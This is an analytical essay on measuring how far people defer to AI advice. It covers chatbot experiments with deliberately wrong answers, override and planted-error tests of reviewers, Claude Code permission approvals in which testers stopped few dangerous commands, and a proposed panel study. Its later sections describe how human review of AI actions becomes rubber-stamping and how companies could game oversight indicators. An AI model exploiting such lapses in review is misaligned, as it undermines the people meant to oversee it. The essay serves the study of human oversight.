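Deference is much safer if people notice bad advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether they do in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person got seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

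The main experiment had 359 participants, and those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people without it, by 12 points out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

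The 80% overstates the harm from bad advice, because many of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Bad advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, but people had consulted the chatbot on only 53% of those puzzles. Assuming that the others did as well as people who had no chatbot, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.53) among those who consulted it. Bad advice therefore led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right in roughly a quarter of the cases where they consulted the chatbot.

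The results also contain an argument for deferring. If the chatbot is right with probability q, the expected accuracy of people who have access to it is

71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q).

People's average accuracy with the chatbot exceeds the 45.8% they scored without it whenever the chatbot is right more than 36% of the time. A chatbot that was wrong half the time left people slightly better off on average, at 51%. The experiment used GPT-4o, and current models would seldom get such puzzles wrong unless someone told them to. Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be the best strategy when the system is statistically superior, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

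People can become more discerning about AI advice. In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, which is less than half but more than the control group's 20%. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often than the control group did.

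Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five hard questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had learned nothing useful about which assistant to trust. The feedback probably made the difference, more than the money. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the two-option questions right, so participants had little knowledge to check the assistant against.

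Everyday life often resembles the version without feedback. For about 40% of their decisions, Hogarth's participants didn't expect ever to find out whether they had been right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people are less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate.

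Outside the laboratory, people seem to check AI output less when it looks finished. Anthropic's fluency index found that when Claude produced something like a document or a small app, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. These differences are small, and a chat log doesn't record someone opening the app to see whether it works. When Anthropic asked 129 people on its courses how they check Claude's work, they mostly described comparing it with something outside the conversation. The biggest obstacle was not knowing enough about the subject.

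### Overrides and planted errors

Several measures come closer to influence than a share of choices does, though each can mislead in both directions.

| Measure | It can look worrying when | It can look reassuring when |
|---|---|---|
| How often people override AI | The AI is seldom wrong | People reject good and bad advice alike |
| How often people regret a choice later | They regret unaided choices just as often | They still believe what misled them |
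| How well people decide unaided | Nobody needs the skill any more | They could decide alone but never do |
| How well people predict the system | It knows more than they do | They can foresee its decisions but not change them |

Overrides are the easiest sign of human influence to count, but the override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are exercising judgement. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them bad, and each rejects 100, an override rate of 10%. One uses judgement and rejects 80 bad recommendations and 20 good ones. The other rejects at random, and so rejects about 10 bad ones and 90 good ones.

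Telling people to be more sceptical may lead more reviewers to reject advice at random. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an evaluation of three interventions against overreliance. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also proposes planting errors, which would distinguish careful reviewers from those who decide at random. A bank, for example, could take real loan files, change the AI's recommendation so that it contradicts the evidence, and mix them into the day's work. The altered files should be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them, and the bank would have to stop any that reviewers approved. It should also count how many sound recommendations each reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects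 everything would catch every altered file. With 50 altered files, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful department from one that approves everything.

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Code's permission requests. According to the blog Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic used such results to justify letting Claude Code ask for permission less often, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from tired reviewers.

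Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of these requests in ordinary use. That figure alone would prove little, since most commands are harmless, but the planted cases make it look like rubber-stamping. Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they seem to exercise judgement when the question is large enough to be worth reading.

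As people get used to Claude Code, the proportion of sessions in which they approve everything in advance rises from 20% to more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. But they also interrupt it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. Whether these people seem to be losing or gaining control therefore depends on whether a researcher counts approvals or interruptions.

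A commenter on the forum post points out that planted errors test only the failures somebody thought to plant. They also don't test the organisation around the reviewer. She may spot a bad decision and keep quiet because she fears being held liable, or report it and wait months for anyone to act. The bank could cover part of this by recording whether the rejected loan was stopped and how long that took.

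### Regret, unaided skill and prediction

Regret is a useful measure for personal choices, where no outsider can say what the right answer was. Researchers could ask people a month later whether they would make the same choice again, and ask the same about choices they made without AI. If people regret 10% of both, AI has made no difference. Researchers could also ask whether people regret their overall use of AI, as did the chat donors who told Cheng and colleagues that they used it more than they wanted to. Asking about regret would miss the cases that Sharma and colleagues found most often, in which people go on believing something false.

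Researchers have to take the AI away for a while to find out whether people can still decide without it. In two of Shaw and Nave's experiments, each person faced one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot. A single session gives a baseline, but showing a decline would require giving the same people similar tests over months or years, alongside a group who used AI less. Shaw and Nave cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) which suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it. Testing this sort of skill matters more than testing mental arithmetic among people who always carry a phone, because hospitals will sometimes have to manage when the system is down.

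Prediction is the least developed of the four measures. The forum post suggests that people have less power when they can't foresee important features of what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision is in control, while one who prompts an image generator until something pleasing appears is closer to a curator. The post also objects to measuring power only by how much a person could bring about. Someone with a remote control for the universe and no labels on the buttons could do anything, but wouldn't be empowered because they couldn't predict what each button would do.

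A test could show people a request and ask whether the AI will get it right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who always answers "yes" will score 90% without knowing anything, so the test should measure how many of the errors people foresee. We shouldn't expect people to predict the answers themselves. Ruth wouldn't need to ask the chatbot which fridge to buy if she could predict its choice, but she should be able to predict whether it will favour shops that pay its owner.

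Planted errors seem the best of these measures for supervised work, because they show whether a person would disagree when needed. Tests of unaided skill instead measure whether people could resume doing the work themselves.

### What the share can show

A share of choices measures exposure. How many choices go wrong because of AI depends on two other quantities as well:

choices that follow bad advice = AI's share of choices × how often its advice is bad × how often people accept bad advice.

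A rising share of choices made with AI advice does not by itself show that people have lost influence. It shows only how much is at stake if the advice is bad and people don't notice. Suppose AI advises on 20% of choices, 10% of that advice is wrong, and people accept 80% of the wrong advice. People then follow bad advice in 1.6% of all choices. If the share doubles to 40% and the error rate falls to 4%, that figure drops to about 1.3%, and people are better off than before. If the share doubles and the error rate stays at 10%, the figure rises to 3.2%.

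People who worry about gradual disempowerment can reasonably reply that this arithmetic treats each choice separately. Imagine that a town's 1,000 households each book one holiday a year, and its only travel agency needs 300 of those bookings to survive. When AI agents handle 60% of the bookings, the travel agency still has 400. At 75% it has 250, and it closes. Ruth handed over her bookings because she could always go back, and now she can't. No household made a bad or irreversible choice, and none was misled. The rise from 60% to 75% removed the alternative for everybody, even though the rise from 50% to 60% had done no damage.

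Errors also add up differently when everyone relies on the same system. If 1,000 people have separate advisers, each wrong 5% of the time, then on a typical day between 36 and 64 of them get bad advice. If they share one AI model that is wrong 5% of the time, then on most days nobody gets bad advice, but on one day in 20 all 1,000 get the same bad advice. The decision share and the average error rate are the same in both cases.

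Evidence that individuals feel or even become more capable doesn't show whether people are losing influence over society. Participants in Beacock and colleagues' study rarely thought that AI had increased their influence over the labour market, government or the technology itself, and one spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about where it was taking society. The low rates of severe distortion don't settle the question either. *Who's in Charge?* notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. People could hold accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still find that employers and governments no longer needed them.

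The sceptics are right that a rising share is not itself a loss of influence, and the collective argument doesn't show that the share alone can measure one. It would become evidence only alongside a record of what alternatives to AI remain. If AI's share of loan decisions rose to 80% while banks kept enough trained staff to take over, and those staff still caught most errors planted to test them, people would have given up work but little control. The same share would suggest a much greater loss of control at a bank where nobody had assessed a loan for five years.

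## How a combined study could settle the disagreements

One study could measure both AI's share of people's choices and how well they manage without it, but the same people would have to answer questions, keep a diary and share their records. Suppose researchers recruit a panel of 5,000 adults from randomly chosen addresses and repeat this design every year:

| Part | Who takes part | What it contributes |
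|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | All 5,000 | Conscious use, reasons for not using AI, and the personal details needed for weighting |
| One diary day with an AI column | All 5,000 | Waking minutes, and minutes with AI during each activity |
| A week of prompts about choices | 1,500, picked at random | How many choices people make, and AI's part in them |
| Phone records and chatbot histories | Everyone who agrees to donate them | Short and forgotten uses, and what people asked for |
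| A follow-up a month later | The same 1,500 | Regret, and how well people decide without AI |

The phone records cover two weeks, with the diary day in the first and the prompts in the second. Because researchers choose at random which donors get prompts, they can compare the two groups' records. If chatbot use rises only in the prompted group, the questions in the prompts are changing people's behaviour.

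The questionnaire can reduce some memory errors with little extra effort. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asks people to look over their past month of chats before they estimate how many messages they send a day. This helps only with chatbots that keep a history, and some people will guess anyway.

In the follow-up, people review choices they listed during the prompt week, including those made with AI and those made without it. The follow-up should ask separately about how a choice turned out and about leaving it to AI. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using an AI agent, some rated the result a success but regretted that the agent had acted without their permission. The follow-up should also ask whether AI led the person to the choice. *Who's in Charge?* counted regret only when the person linked it to AI's influence, since people also regret many things unrelated to a chatbot.

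### Correcting the diaries with logs

Suppose all 5,000 diaries average 6 minutes of chatbot use. Among people who donated their records, the diaries average 9 minutes and the logs for the same day average 12. Publishing the 12 minutes as a national figure would be wrong, because donors in this example use chatbots more than other people do. But their records show how much the diaries miss, and researchers can apply that ratio to everyone:

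6 × (12 ÷ 9) = 8 minutes,

or 0.9% of 898 waking minutes.

This assumes that people who don't donate forget the same proportion of their use as donors do. If the ratio differs between, say, older and younger donors, researchers can calculate a separate ratio for each group. They can use the formula for misreported choices to correct the answers to the prompts.

### Studies that have linked answers to records

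The largest precedent is Anthropic's survey, launched in April 2026, which linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. The company sampled and classified up to 20 sessions per person, and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

People who automated more of their sessions were more optimistic about AI's future effect on their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. They were also more likely to say AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill.

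Twenty sessions give only a rough estimate of how much of one person's use is automated. If half of the sessions are automated, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and with five sessions it is about 44. Errors of this size tend to make the link between use and attitudes look weaker than it is.

The sample is a bigger problem because everyone in it uses Claude, about 30% work in computing or mathematics (compared with 4% of American employees), and only 12% are women. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. If that gap held generally, the average automated share would be almost 3 points lower in a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

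An earlier OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), compared users' answers to an optional 11-question pop-up survey with automatic labels of the same users' conversations. The survey appeared only on the website, while the new voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed some voice mode users, a group it was partly meant to study.

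Independent researchers have worked with far fewer people. Cheng and colleagues compared reported and recorded roles for 52 people. Sehgal and colleagues studied 408. Unlike other log studies, theirs had a record of every paid task on which these people could have used ChatGPT, so they could calculate the share of tasks on which each person used it. Most of the 408 had used ChatGPT for help at some point, but only 13.5% had done so on at least 2% of their tasks.

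Neither study prompted people about their everyday choices, but researchers in other fields have combined prompts with logs. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, people answered eight prompts a day for a week while the same app recorded how long they used communication apps, text messages and calls. A study of AI use could do the same and add the chatbot histories.

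### How many days to log

One logged day per person is enough to estimate a national average if the sample is large and covers every day of the week. Researchers need more days per person to identify heavy users, because a single day may be unusual for that person.

Culverhouse, Adair and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, calculated how many. They used seven days of phone records from 100 Android users and 129 iPhone users. For a single day, reliability was 0.69 on Android and 0.71 on iPhones, which means that about 70% of the variation in daily screen time came from stable differences between people. The reliability of an average over k days is

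k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one day. With r at 0.69, two days give 0.82 and three give 0.87. The usual target is 0.80, so two days look sufficient. But r could plausibly be as low as 0.63, in which case two days would fall just short, so the cautious choice is three. One of the three should be at the weekend, when people used their phones about 16 minutes less.

The three-day minimum is for total screen time among parents of small children, whose routines may be unusually regular. Culverhouse and colleagues warn against applying it to particular apps or to habits over longer periods. Chatbot use probably varies more from day to day. If its single-day reliability were 0.3, three days of logging would give a reliability of only 0.56, and reaching 0.80 would take ten days. Two weeks would be enough to reach 0.80 as long as single-day reliability was at least 0.22,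 so the design uses two weeks of logging.

Logging activity over a long period is harder on iPhones because Apple restricts other companies' access to detailed activity data. The iPhone users in the study had to send a screenshot every day. Only 62% of them managed seven valid days in a row, compared with 93% of Android users, whose app sent the data automatically. Those who managed it were more likely to be white and to have a degree. Sending two weekly summaries and one screenshot of the diary day would be less work for iPhone users than sending 14 daily screenshots.

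### From 5,000 people to 1,330 records

If 80% of the panel are willing to donate and a third of those complete the process, the researchers will have

5,000 × 0.8 × ⅓ ≈ 1,330

sets of records.

The rates come from Zhao and colleagues' summary of the study of German Facebook users. The study itself, *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024), reports more encouraging detailed counts. Of 913 people, 725 were willing to donate, and 345 donated at least one file that the researchers could match to their answers. That is 48% of the willing and 38% of everyone. At the 38% rate, a panel of 5,000 would include about 1,890 donors.

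But those 913 had already agreed to do an extra task, and they belonged to a panel whose members let software track a device. *Can't get enough data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking at the end of a survey typically yields no more than 25%, or 1,250 of 5,000. So planning for 1,330 seems sensible.

Even fewer people would donate chatbot histories, about 650 at the same rates, because only about half of American adults use chatbots. The other half could still donate phone records, which would show no chatbot use. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 people, 2.7 with 1,330 and 3.8 with 650.

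Money may not raise these numbers much. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the study of Character.AI users, participants got $4 for the survey and could earn another $20 by sharing their chats, which 21% did. Practical help looks more promising. Of the 41 willing Germans who explained why they hadn't donated, 83% mentioned a technical problem, such as trouble downloading or unpacking the files.

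### What weighting can repair

Everyone answers the questionnaire, including people who don't donate, so researchers can estimate each person's chance of donating from their age, education, reported AI use and other answers. They can then weight each donor by one divided by that chance. If 40% of frequent chatbot users donate, each of those donors gets a weight of 2.5 and represents herself and 1.5 other frequent users.

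Weighting fails when donors differ from otherwise similar people who refused. Suppose 40% of frequent users donate, and AI settles 10% of their choices but 20% of the choices of those who refuse, perhaps because people who rely on AI most have the most private histories. The true figure for frequent users is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. The weighted estimate is still 10%, because the researchers assume that frequent users who refused are like those who donated.

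The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Keusch and colleagues found no difference in how often donors and non-donors said they used Facebook. Sehgal and colleagues had ChatGPT histories for 767 people, of whom 425 later shared their task records. Those who shared these records and those who didn't both had about one conversation every four days. But all 767 had already donated once, out of 2,884 who were eligible, so the comparison leaves out the people who refused the first time. In Keusch's (2025) survey of older adults, people who donated activity data from their phones were healthier and more active than the sample as a whole.

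The questionnaire should measure trust in AI companies because it may affect who donates. In the German study, people willing to donate were more likely to finish if they trusted Facebook less. If the same applies to AI companies, donors will include too many people who are wary of chatbots and may leave fewer decisions to them.

### Results that would decide each dispute

Researchers should publish their criteria before collecting data, because almost any result can seem to support either side afterwards. The thresholds below are judgments, but the study would be large enough to test them.

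**Can people report their own AI use?** Defenders of self-reports should expect a correlation of at least 0.7 between reported and logged chatbot time, and expect people to recognise AI's part in their choices about equally often from year to year. Supporters of logs should expect a correlation close to the 0.38 found for other media, or a recognition rate that shifts by 10 points or more. With 650 chatbot histories, the margin of error on the correlation would be at most about 0.07. About 200 of the 1,500 people who get prompts would also donate their histories. If they consulted a chatbot on 10% of their choices, they would supply roughly 490 such choices a year, enough to detect a change of about 7 points in the recognition rate.

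If the two tests give different results, with a low correlation but steady recognition, then surveys can follow the national trend but can't identify heavy users. People might also report their minutes well and their delegation badly, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. Researchers could then rely on surveys to measure attention but would need logs to measure decisions.

**What counts as a decision?** A study can test whether the definition affects the conclusions, though it can't settle which definition is right. Each year, researchers would calculate the share of choices that AI settled, the share in which people consulted AI or delegated to it, and the share that also includes choices involving feeds and search summaries. If all three rise and fall together and rank age groups in the same order, a narrow definition is enough to track change. If the broadest share rises by at least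 three percentage points while the others stay level, those who want to count feeds are right that a narrow definition misses something.

To test whether AI's share depends on how small a choice people count, half of the 1,500 participants could see examples of very small choices, such as which mug to use, before listing their own, which would make their lists longer. If AI's share stayed at 10%, the size of the choices counted would hardly matter. If it fell to 5%, the share would mean little by itself, and only comparisons that used the same wording would be informative.

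**Does a rising share show a loss of influence?** After two years, researchers would divide the 1,500 people into thirds by how much AI's share of their choices had grown. The sceptics would be right about individuals if the third with the most growth scored as well as the others on tests without AI and regretted no more of their choices. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations in their scores relative to the others, or a rise in regret, would favour the opposite view. With 500 people in each third, the margin of error would be about 0.12 standard deviations. Many of the people Beacock and colleagues interviewed felt more capable, but that feeling wouldn't count as evidence for either side.

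People who are ill or overworked may both delegate more to AI and do worse on tests, so a fall in scores wouldn't prove that AI caused it. To test whether it did, researchers could recruit volunteers from outside the panel, give a randomly chosen few hundred of them a free AI agent for a year, and compare them with the volunteers who had to wait for theirs.

The questionnaire should also ask whether people could still get the same help from a person, for example at a bank branch or a travel agency. If those options disappeared as AI's share rose, that would support the worry about gradual disempowerment even if nobody's skills had declined. The panel can't replace a separate data series on institutions, though.

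### Privacy and access

The combined records would reveal more about a person than any one part, because they would link her private chats to her diary, choices and regrets. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting "the least intrusive representation" of the data that can still answer the question. For the decision share, that means having a model, rather than a researcher, read the chats.

Cheng and colleagues' tool comes close to this, and participants could inspect its labels before deciding whether to share them. But Gemini did the labelling, so a second AI company processed conversations people had with ChatGPT or Claude. A smaller model running on the participant's own computer would avoid this but would probably make more labelling errors. The consent form should also name every set of records that the researchers intend to link. In their form, Sehgal and colleagues said only that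 they might connect the answers to "prior research records".

Companies would still decide what an export contains. A panel that collected only ChatGPT histories would also miss part of most people's AI use, since 76.5% of donors in Sehgal and colleagues' study used another AI service more than once a month. Aggregated statistics like OpenAI's can't supply the missing data, because researchers can't match them to individual panel members.

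Companies also revise their measures. Anthropic changed its sampling and added a new classifier in the same edition that introduced the linked survey. The panel's researchers will have to update their methods too. But with the donors' permission, they can keep a fixed set of donated conversations and label it with both the old and the new model. Any difference between the two sets of labels would come from the model, not from a change in behaviour.

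### Gaming the indicator

Once a government or an investor cares about a published figure, companies have a reason to influence it. Suppose a regulator limits the share of purchases that AI agents may make on their own, and one company's agent makes 30 of every 100 purchases that way. The company could add a "confirm" button. Its logs would then show no autonomous purchases, even if customers pressed the button without reading anything. A company that wanted to impress investors could inflate its figure by counting every search summary as a decision made with AI.

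The panel is harder to manipulate than a company's logs because its members report who made each choice and whether they checked it. But companies that knew who was in the panel could show those people different screens, so researchers should keep the membership secret and have donors request their own exports, even though a direct link from the provider would avoid most of the technical trouble. Researchers should also publish the shares for advice, delegation and feeds separately. The company with the "confirm" button could still lower its delegation figure, but those 30 purchases would move to advice, where a sudden jump would be easy to spot.
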